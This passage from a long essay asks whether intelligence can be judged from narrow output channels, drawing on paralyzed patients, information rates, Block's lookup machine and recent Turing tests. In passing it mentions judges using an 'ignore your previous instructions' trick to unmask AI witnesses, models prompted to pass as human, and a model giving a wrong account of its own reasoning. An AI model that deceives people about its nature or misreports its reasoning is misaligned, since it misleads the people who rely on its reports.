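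| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

A longer start always helped, but no pair did as well as the starting model would have done alone. A short start from a better model could even be worse than none. Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.8 percent of the problems alone, but only 42.2 percent when it took over early from Llama-3.1-70B. When it took over halfway through the larger model's solution, it still did slightly worse than it did alone.

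Lu and colleagues suggest that models are better at continuing reasoning begun by a model from their own family, because each family has its own style. Their accuracy figures don't support this very well. Llama-3.1-8B finished Gemma-3-4B's solutions more successfully than Gemma-3-1B did at every cutoff point. It also did better with a start from Gemma than with one from the larger Llama. A simpler explanation is that accuracy depends on the finisher's ability and the quality of the start.

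The experiment can't show whether the trouble came from taking over another model's work or from the interruption itself, because no model resumed its own solution. Two models only started solutions, and the other two only finished them. The finishers also received a different prompt from the one they had when working alone, which may have affected their scores.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, studied what the second model gets from the first one's reasoning. They used three stronger open models as providers and four weaker ones as receivers. The problems came from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers; MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning; and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about working out who has which attributes. They split each provider's reasoning into ten segments and gave a receiver the first segment, then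 the first two, and so on. The receiver had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning first in the other.

With the complete reasoning, the receivers did almost as well as the providers. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. By themselves, the receivers solved 16 to 46 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 70 to 84 percent for the providers. But complete reasoning usually contains the answer, which takes little intelligence to copy.

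When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, copying explains most of their success. In 94.5 percent of the cases where both models got the problem right, the receiver first succeeded only once the correct answer had appeared in the text. With Qwen3-4B as the provider, all four receivers also had nearly the same accuracy at each stage, although their own abilities were very different. The intelligence behind these answers was therefore almost entirely the provider's.

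On MMLU-Pro, the better receivers stayed ahead through most of the reasoning, and 64.4 percent of first successes came before the answer was explicit. Here the receivers were contributing their own knowledge.

When receivers could continue reasoning on AIME, 88 percent of first successes came before the answer had appeared. The receivers could probably have solved some of these problems without help, so the figure overstates how much the unfinished reasoning contributed. On ZebraLogic, receivers that could continue reasoning had seen an average of 38 percent of the parts of the answer when they first succeeded, compared with 83 percent when they had to answer immediately. They must have worked out or correctly guessed much of the rest. In these cases, both models contributed to the solution, though neither was present from beginning to end.

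Both experiments use small open models, well behind the leading systems of 2026, and hand over from a stronger model to a weaker one. The first model never returns to correct the second's work, and neither experiment switches models at every word. They therefore provide little evidence about how well equally able strangers would do if they took turns throughout.

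## What a narrow output channel hides

A doctor who can add only one word to a diagnosis knows far more than that word conveys. Some people, such as Stephen Hawking, live for years with an output channel almost as narrow. Hawking had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He lost his voice in 1985 and began using a hand switch to choose words on a computer screen, at up to 15 words a minute. When his hand grew too weak, he used a cheek muscle instead, and at one point he could produce only about one word a minute. He kept publishing physics papers. If a rich output channel were part of what intelligence is, Hawking would have become less intelligent each time he lost a way to express himself, and hardly anyone thinks he did.

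Jean-Dominique Bauby had an even narrower channel. He edited the French magazine *Elle* until a stroke in December 1995 left him able to move little except his left eyelid. A helper recited the alphabet, starting with the most common letters in French, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted. An average word took about two minutes. He dictated a book this way, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, which came out in 1997, a few days before he died.

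Bauby writes in the book that he prepared for these sessions by going over each sentence many times in his head, changing words, and learning the text by heart before the helper arrived. None of that editing went through the channel, so a visitor would have seen only a man blinking. Composing this way also required a good memory, so Molaison could have blinked out a short answer but not a chapter like this.

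Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't depend on motor abilities, and they cite Hawking along with two imaginary cases, an alien who talks to us by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat. Will Conner, who quotes the passage in a comment on Daily Nous, objects that Hawking was nothing like a brain in a vat, since he had a body and acted on his own initiative. Conner thinks the serious reason for requiring a body is that an intelligent agent has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it.

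Conner is right that Hawking's case can't show that intelligence needs no feedback. But a narrow output channel doesn't rule out feedback, since a short question can get a long answer.

### Testing people who can barely move

Bauby had locked-in syndrome, which usually results from a stroke in the brainstem, where nerve fibres pass from the brain to the muscles. According to *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*, the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, stays mostly unaffected. The condition is rare, and Norway, with 5.5 million people, had 51 patients in 2021. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* distinguishes three forms. In the classic form, patients can blink and move their eyes up and down. In the incomplete form, they also have some other movement, often in a finger or toe. In the total form, they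 can't move at all.

The same study lists preserved basic cognitive abilities among the criteria for diagnosing locked-in syndrome. A patient who seemed unable to think wouldn't get the diagnosis, so it is partly true by definition that people with the syndrome can think. Only separate tests can show how well they think, but *The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* points out that all the standard tests require some movement.

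In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues adapted a set of cognitive tests so that ten paralyzed patients could answer with their eyes. Patients with damage only in the brainstem did about as well as healthy people. Those who did worse generally had damage elsewhere too. *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome* (2026) confirms that such additional damage can occur. Ten patients are very few, but the pattern suggests that paralysis itself did little harm to their thinking.

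ALS is a less clear case. *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that about half of patients have cognitive deficits, mostly mild, and that 5 to 15 percent develop dementia. The diagnosis alone therefore doesn't show that a patient's mind is unaffected. The evidence that Hawking's was unaffected comes from his work.

Most studies of ALS used tests that weren't adapted to patients who have trouble moving. Suppose a test allows one minute to list words beginning with S, and a patient can write only eight words a minute. The score can't be higher than eight, even if the patient thought of 20. An examiner can correct for this by timing the patient as they copy the same words.

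Patients who cannot move reliably need another channel. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes one such patient, who answered through a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into choices on a screen. The patient had to learn which symbols belong together. Someone who has learned that A goes with B and B with C will usually match A with C without further teaching, and the patient did too. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence because it comes from a single case.

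All these tests measure performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. Capacity is what they could do with adequate means of expression. A good performance is strong evidence of capacity because people rarely solve hard problems by accident, but a poor one is much weaker evidence of incapacity. Someone may do badly because of slow hand movements, a misunderstood instruction or a bad night's sleep.

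Bauby could revise a sentence in his head before dictating it, but a language model's written steps are part of its working memory. A ten-token limit would therefore restrict its reasoning as well as its expression. Developers can avoid this by letting the model write thousands of tokens that the user never sees.

### Patients who seem unresponsive

Some people with severe brain injuries don't respond to requests, and their doctors can't tell from the bedside whether they understand. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) studied 353 adults examined at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Staff first tested each patient's visible responses on a standard scale. Within a week, they recorded the patient's brain activity during commands such as "imagine playing tennis" or "imagine opening and closing your hand". They used functional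 MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. To pass, a patient generally had to keep responding over several minutes, which made a chance result unlikely.

Of the 241 patients who had shown no visible response to commands, 60 (25 percent) followed them in the scanner or on EEG. But the method detected only 43 (38 percent) of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands, and in earlier trials it had missed some healthy volunteers. If it was equally likely to miss a seemingly unresponsive patient who could follow commands, about two-thirds of the 241 could do so. That is a guess, because the two groups differed in how badly injured they were.

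The 25 percent figure isn't a reliable estimate for all such patients either. The share ranged from 2 to 45 percent across centres, which recruited different kinds of patients and used different tasks. Many participants had also survived for months and reached a specialized hospital.

To pass, a patient has to understand the command, remember it and keep their attention on it. This takes some intelligence, but the study doesn't show how much these patients have kept, and their injuries may have impaired them badly. The study therefore adds little to the argument from Hawking and Bauby that intelligence can remain intact. It is much better evidence that observers can miss thinking altogether. *Can she hear me?* notes that movement was traditionally doctors' only reliable sign of these abilities. Doctors needed output to detect thinking, and brain recordings let some patients provide it without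 moving.

A few can use this channel to answer questions. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues asked one man about his family and told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking around his home for the other. He got five out of six questions right, though each answer took minutes of scanning. *What names for covert awareness?* reports a proposal to reserve the term "functional locked-in syndrome" for patients who can communicate this way, rather than use it for everyone who follows a command.

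### Bodies and learning

Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, and Bauby was 43 when he had his stroke. A critic can say, as with adult amnesia, that both men were using abilities they had acquired earlier. On this view, people need bodily action to become intelligent, even if they can later manage without it.

Animal experiments give the objection some support. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported raising pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge depth and to reach out a paw when they approached a surface. The kittens in the baskets didn't, though they caught up after a few days of moving freely.

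Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about people. To learn to ride a bicycle, someone has to repeatedly wobble, feel the wobble and correct it. Jiang also cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who argues that perception first became valuable because it guided action. But his claim is about how brains evolved, and it doesn't follow that each child has to repeat the process.

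Children who have never been able to move normally provide a more direct test. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles by destroying nerve cells in the spinal cord. Many children with it never walk, and without treatment the worst affected never sit up unaided. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease and found that, on average, they were as intelligent as their healthy siblings.

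Cerebral palsy is harder to interpret because the early brain damage that affects movement can also affect other abilities directly, and roughly half the people who have it also have an intellectual disability. The other half are still relevant. The Irish writer Christy Brown could control little except his left foot, and doctors told his mother that his mind was defective. In his autobiography, he recalls that when he was five, he took a piece of chalk from his sister with his toes, and his family discovered that the doctors were wrong.

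These cases count against the view that a child has to walk or handle objects normally to become intelligent, but they don't show that a child could do without action altogether. Children with spinal muscular atrophy can look where they want, and most can talk. A child who says "higher" to a parent holding a toy can see what happens as a result. A child who could never move, even their eyes, would have no ordinary way to show what they had learned, so such a case could hardly settle the question.

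A language model starts out more like the kitten in the basket, because it learns to predict text that people wrote. Later, developers often train it on its own attempts at problems and reward the ones that succeed. This is a kind of learning from action, although the action is writing.

### Bits per second

English text carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from what came before. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use this figure to measure an expert typist:

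2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

We can roughly compare other channels using the same five bits per word. The speeds of the two brain implants and the narrator also come from their article.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Bauby's blinking | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Hawking's cheek switch, at its slowest | 1 | 0.08 |
| Hawking's hand switch | 15 | 1.3 |
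| Implant that decodes intended handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech | 62 | 5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator of a presentation | 160 | 13 |

A language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces roughly 37 words, or nearly 190 bits by this count, in that second, more than 4,000 times Bauby's rate. Anyone who considers Bauby intelligent therefore can't deny that a model is intelligent on the grounds that it sends too few bits per second.

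In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated a much higher rate for speech, averaging about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. *Professional or Amateur?* explains that speakers produce around six syllables a second, and that languages spoken with faster syllables carry less information in each one. Coupé's team accounted for how well one syllable predicts the next, but not for everything a listener can predict from the sentence and the topic. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) describes their figure as the rate at the level of speech sounds, and cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words. Both figures can be right, because the information in a message depends on how much of it the receiver could already guess.

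Zheng and Meister argue that people manage only about 10 bits per second in almost any task, including tasks that need no fast movement. In one type of competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second (65 / 5.5). Their table also lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, so "about 10" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

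The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) of *The New York Times* that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, puts a number on this. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

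But this estimate treats every joint as moving independently. A walker's left knee is fairly predictable from the right one, so the true figure must be lower. Zheng and Meister also count only differences that matter to the task, so they deliberately leave out details such as how hard a typist hits the keys, which doesn't affect the text. Sauerbrei accepts their conclusion for conscious tasks.

Jiang also points out that these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies on a fixed task, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that is never expressed. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having such a stream an illusion, and the blindfolded players' results are some evidence for that view. But the players had to show what they had taken in by solving the cube, so the test measured only thinking that served that task.

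A fixed interface can hide differences between users. In *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, people chose among 32 targets, one every 1.5 seconds, which limited them to 200 bits a minute. The software could extract 364 bits a minute from one user's brain signals and 1,262 from another's. Using the interface, they achieved 153 and 200. The second user's signal carried more than three times as much information, but an observer who saw only their choices would have thought the two fairly similar.

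### Forty moves of chess

A channel can carry very little information and still reveal a lot of skill. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a move carries at most log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits. Forty moves carry at most 205 bits, which an expert typist produces in about 20 seconds. Six yes-or-no answers can identify one of 35 moves, since 2⁶ is 64, so someone who could answer once every two seconds could communicate all 40 moves in eight minutes.

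Suppose that three of the 35 moves in each position are good. A person choosing at random would find a good move 40 times in a row with probability

(3/35)⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴³.

A game like that practically rules out luck and shows the player's skill, because so few of the available moves would have been good. A grandmaster may think for 20 minutes about a move that takes five bits to send. A strong player sends fewer bits than a random one, because an expert watching can already narrow the next move down to two or three.

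Still, the game is evidence only of skill at chess, and chess programs that can do nothing else beat every human. Showing broader ability requires more varied questions, but not necessarily a faster channel.

### What text cannot exercise

Other abilities never show up in text, however many bits it carries. A surgeon can describe very well in writing how to tie a knot inside a wound, but has to use their hands to tie one. Writing about a sonata doesn't exercise the skills in Jiang's example of piano playing, which include controlling the force of each keystroke, moving the fingers independently and constantly correcting by ear.

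A narrow output channel also hides timing. A drummer who comes in half a second late has made a mistake, but someone playing chess by post can take a week over a move. Most text interfaces wait for the reply. Even when a language model controls a robot, whether the robot catches a ball depends on its motors and sensors, and on how fast the commands arrive.

Surgery and drumming require dexterity and timing. Whether these are also part of intelligence depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter's definition is turn-based, so being slow doesn't make an agent less intelligent. The psychologist Howard Gardner counts bodily skill as one of several intelligences. On his view, Hawking lost one kind of intelligence but kept the kinds that made him a physicist.

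### When the words are someone else's

The cases of Bauby and Brown show that it is a mistake to assume a silent person has nothing to say. Facilitated communication is an example of the opposite mistake. A helper supports the hand or arm of someone who can't speak, often a person with autism, while they point to letters or type. The method spread through the United States in the early 1990s, when parents and teachers saw people they had thought severely disabled produce fluent sentences.

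In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 people with autism who typed while a helper held their hand. They showed each person and helper a picture that the other couldn't see. When the two pictures were different, nobody typed the name of the picture shown to the person with autism, and sometimes they typed the name of the helper's picture instead. The intelligence in the fluent sentences came from the helpers, who were generally sincere and didn't realize that they were guiding the hand.

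More text would not have exposed the mistake, because a helper can produce a whole book as easily as a sentence. Likewise, 40 excellent moves in the chess game prove that a strong player is involved, but that player may be at the other end of a hidden earpiece. Wheeler's test worked because it gave the person with autism information that the helper didn't have.

Bauby's method left less room for this error because his helper recited the letters and he had to choose. Prediction software falls in between. If a program offers five likely next words and the user picks one, the user contributes at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and the program supplies the rest. Jiang argues that a decoded signal should count as someone's own communication only if they select it and confirm it. This safeguard fails if a helper can influence the confirmation.

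People may have made both mistakes about Rom Houben, a Belgian who was injured in a car crash in 1983. For more than 20 years, his doctors believed he was unconscious. Brain scans then suggested that he was aware, and in 2009 news media around the world quoted messages he had apparently typed with a helper supporting his hand. The neurologist Steven Laureys, later one of Bodien's co-authors, arranged for Houben to be shown objects and words while the helper was out of the room. When she came back, Houben couldn't type what he had seen. The messages were not his, but he could still have been aware, as the scans suggested.

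## What can be judged from text alone

An intelligent person clearly wrote the messages in Houben's name, and people were mistaken only about who that person was. When a machine writes the text, there may be no intelligence behind it at all. This raises the question of whether a typed conversation can ever show that whatever produced it is intelligent.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test based on typed conversation. He started from an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out from their typed answers which is which, while the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then put a computer in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to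 a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

Turing insisted on typed answers because they draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He didn't want to penalise a machine for its looks or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The witnesses may boast about their strength, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration. He also doubted that education requires particular limbs or senses, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions.

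Text allows questions on almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His imaginary witness takes 30 seconds to add the numbers and gets an answer that is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine would have to make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it is a machine. A machine could therefore think well and still fail for being too unlike a person. Turing accepted this because he meant the test to support conclusions only about machines that pass.

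### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described an imaginary machine that would pass any typed test of up to an hour without being intelligent. He was attacking a definition on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, which even a completely paralyzed person may have. The argument runs as follows:

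1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. So a large enough team could, in principle, list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible.
3. A machine could use this list to reply sensibly to anything.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything isn't enough for intelligence.

If the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block suggests that the programmers could keep the replies consistent by writing down what one particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would say.

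The fourth premise is the questionable one. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for that same conversation and written it down. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Duller programmers would also make the machine's replies worse, which suggests that the intelligence is theirs.

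Block's machine is stateless, meaning that its reply depends only on the conversation so far and a random choice. From the outside, a language model has the same form. If statelessness made Block's machine unintelligent, it would make language models unintelligent too.

But giving Block's machine a memory wouldn't make it intelligent. In a second version, he arranges the replies as a branching tree. We could add a marker that stays at the branch the conversation has reached, so that the machine doesn't have to start from the first sentence each time. The marker's position would record everything said so far, but the machine would be no more intelligent than before. Its lack of intelligence must therefore come from how it produces its replies. Block says its processing lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, though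 he admits he can't say much more.

A language model produces its replies differently from Block's machine. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used Texas as an intermediate step rather than retrieving an answer stored for that exact conversation. Block's reason for comparing his machine to a toaster therefore doesn't apply to the model, though this doesn't prove that the model is intelligent.

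*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language shows its lack of intelligence, and that its inner process does not. One obvious weakness in its behaviour is that its list runs out after an hour. Block answers that people have a limit too, since few could keep going for 90 years and nobody could for 500.

### The size of the list

Suppose a conversation is 100 tokens long, or about 75 words, and each token can be any of 50,000. The number of possible conversations is then

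50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the list wouldn't fit even if every atom could store a whole conversation.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, and leaving them out shortens the list enormously. At one bit per character, 75 words of ordinary English carry about 375 bits, which gives 2³⁷⁵, or about 10¹¹³, plausible conversations. The tree needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so we can ignore the machine's half of the text. That leaves about 10⁵⁶ replies, still more than there are atoms in the Earth, for a spoken conversation lasting less than half a minute. For an hour's test, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

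Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. If that definition were right, nothing could have the capacity without being intelligent, not even an imaginary machine in a larger universe. But a judge in a real test wants to know whether a real machine is intelligent, and a machine that couldn't exist in our universe is no reason to doubt that it is.

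### Conversation as an interactive proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block is right in principle and asks what a judge can conclude in practice. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. One person questions another, instead of checking a proof line by line, and becomes convinced of a claim because the other person could answer reliably only if the claim were true.

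Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks of points and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its points until it is unrecognizable, and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures differ, Peter can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and he would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. By repeating the test, Victoria can make the chance of error as small as she likes without ever seeing a proof.

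Shieber thinks a Turing test works in a similar way, with each conversation a sample from all the conversations the judge could have started. Suppose a machine can cope with at most half of them. The chance that it would still cope with more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is below

e^(−k/16).

A machine's chance of passing by luck is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A judge can therefore infer from a sample of conversations that a passing machine has a general capacity.

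The judge can also rule out a machine that answers from a stored list. Each extra bit in the judge's questions doubles the number of possible questions, and so doubles the size of the list. Shieber calculates a generous upper limit on how much information the universe could hold, which is 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁶⁴. At one bit per character, a list that filled the universe would therefore fail after about 670 characters of questions, or about 140 words. Shieber puts this at less than a minute of conversation, though it would take a little longer if the machine talked as much as the judge. More recent physics lowers the limit to about 10¹²⁰ bits, which reduces the questions to 80 words.

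The same calculation can be done for an actual language model. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 43, so a list of the same size would fail after about 43 characters, or eight or nine words. The model therefore can't be holding a long conversation by looking up the whole conversation in a list.

This assumes that judges choose their questions from the whole range of language. Many just ask "How is your day going?", and a machine could have stored replies for that. Block suggests combining a smaller list with the tricks of ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA looks for key words and turns what the user typed into a question, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?". Such a hybrid could do quite well against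 a judge who wasn't trying to expose it as a machine.

An interactive proof also convinces only the person asking the questions. Someone who reads a published transcript can't tell whether the judge chose topics that the machine was known to handle well. Shieber compares this to a rigged product demonstration.

Shieber claims only that Block's machine no longer gives us a reason to doubt that a machine with this general capacity and no giant list must be intelligent. He doesn't claim to have shown that it must be. Block also describes a computer that needs no giant list and works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks it would only mimic your philosophy, not do any. That is much less obvious than his verdict on the first machine, because the calculation includes everything that happens in your brain while you think. Block made a similar remark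 about a robot that simulates someone's psychology, but according to Shieber, Block later said the remark went too far.

### Whether words are enough

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that typed words are not enough to judge intelligence by. Around 1990 he proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to do everything a person can do in the world, such as recognizing a cat or picking up a cup, as well as talk about it. He argues that words must at some point connect to things one can see and handle, because a dictionary explains words only in terms of other words. Someone who knew no Chinese could look up word after word in a dictionary written only in Chinese without ever learning what any of them meant.

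This test brings back the physical abilities that Turing wanted to leave out, and Hawking would have failed it. Harnad could reply that Hawking learned his words while he could still move, but that argument is about how words get their meaning, not what a judge needs to see. Harnad also thought that only a machine with a robot's abilities was likely to pass the typed test. If so, the text would be indirect evidence of those abilities. The fluency of language models counts against that prediction, although the typed test he had in mind was a correspondence that could last a lifetime.

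John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument is meant to show that text is the wrong kind of evidence of understanding. Searle imagines sitting in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer also only follows rules, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

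The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single nerve cell to understand English, and the understanding might belong to the room as a whole. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Shieber dismisses the argument without really refuting it, saying that it rests on an article of faith that is "too woolly to argue against".

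The rule book in Searle's Chinese room can't be a list of replies, because the list would be too large. It must contain general methods for working out answers. If someone passes in a new mathematics problem and gets back a correct solution, those methods have solved it, whether or not anyone or anything in the room understands Chinese. Searle's argument therefore challenges the claim that text proves understanding, but unless intelligence requires understanding in his sense, it doesn't challenge the claim that text proves intelligence.

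A third objection applies especially to language models. A model trained on human writing could reproduce the signs of intelligence in it without having what normally causes them. Turing had a similar worry about students, and noted that oral examiners ask follow-up questions to check whether a student has only learned something "parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the interrogator asks why it couldn't be a winter's day. The witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator mentions Christmas, the witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

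Turing's questions about a sonnet would have been a good test in 1950, but people have since discussed that sonnet and his questions many thousands of times. Follow-up questions still work if they raise something new. It is easy to say "I'm sad" without being sad, but much harder to imitate someone who solves a new problem, because the imitation has to contain a correct solution. Even some critics grant that models have solved open problems in mathematics, and if those problems really were open, the models had no solution to copy.

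Mimicry is a more serious worry when a model describes its own thinking. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. ChatGPT said that the person in the text, Vera T. Sós, had a female name. The explanation is sensible, but Rapaport asks whether it describes what happened or is just more plausible text. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was also plausible, but it was wrong. Although a correct answer is good evidence that a system can solve a problem, the system's explanation doesn't reliably show how it did so.

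Rapaport thinks that a judge in a Turing test needs only the output, and that whether something is intelligent depends on the judge, much as the winner of a television cooking contest depends on the judges' tastes. This view describes well how people come to treat machines as intelligent. But it makes it hard to say that a judge was wrong, even though some of the people who talked to ELIZA surely misjudged it.

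### Questions that give a machine away

The cognitive scientist Robert French made the opposite complaint in 1990, that typed questions reveal too much about the witness's body and upbringing. A judge might ask the witness to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, from 0 to 10. Most people think it is a terrible name, though they may find it hard to say why. Their reaction depends on many associations they have picked up by living as human beings. The judge could ask ordinary people a set of such questions beforehand and see which witness's ratings were closer to theirs.

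A machine that had lived differently from humans would fail the Turing test, however intelligent it was. French compares the test to a test of flight devised by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly. Something passes their test only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar, so aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail.

French's argument shows that failing the Turing test is weak evidence against intelligence, as Turing had already accepted, but it doesn't make passing less impressive. French also assumed that a machine would have to live as people do to pick up the associations his questions test. Human writing contains many of these associations, so a model trained on enough of it may rate the name "Flugblogs" as unappetizing, just as people do. If so, such questions test what a witness has read more than whether it has a body.

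### What Turing tests have found

Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have run several tests of about this length. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a public online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for people and 22 percent for ELIZA. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports similar results from a controlled experiment, with 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people.

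In both studies, each judge talked to one witness at a time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the harder version, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to decide which is the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The judges saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes per game. The 1,023 games in the analysis had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. The software delayed the machine's messages to allow for the time a person would take to read, think and type.

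All the language models received a basic prompt with instructions to convince the judge they were human, along with recent news and details of the experiment. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, doesn't know very much and usually replies in fewer than five words. ELIZA and GPT-4o served as controls. If the judges had been guessing, even ELIZA would have won about half the time.

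The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human, in percent.

| Machine | Prompt | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | basic | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | none | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | basic | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human to judges more often than the actual people did. Even with the basic prompt, it met Turing's prediction, since judges identified it correctly only 64 percent of the time.

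These scores are weak evidence of intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model smarter, and even told it to act less knowledgeable. GPT-4o did no better than the far simpler ELIZA, which some judges picked as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence is no longer what mainly distinguishes machines from people in a short chat.

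The judges also asked few questions that tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The judges most likely to be right were those who said something strange, tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, or picked a witness because it didn't know something.

Rapaport uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". The study mostly tested friendly conversation. Shieber's argument depends on something closer to aggressive probing, with questions from the whole range a judge could ask. An expert with an hour and a list of unpublished problems would learn far more about a system's abilities, and wouldn't need a human witness for comparison.

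### Testing memory with text

A five-minute test can't show whether a model has persistent memory, because the whole conversation fits in its context. Molaison might well have passed as an ordinary man for five minutes too, as long as the judge didn't distract him and then ask about something he had said earlier.

Jones and Bergen suggest that longer tests would be more demanding. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a long Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, which gives the judges time for much harder questions. But even if both sides typed nonstop at an expert's 120 words a minute, two hours would produce fewer than 30,000 words, which a current model can process at once.

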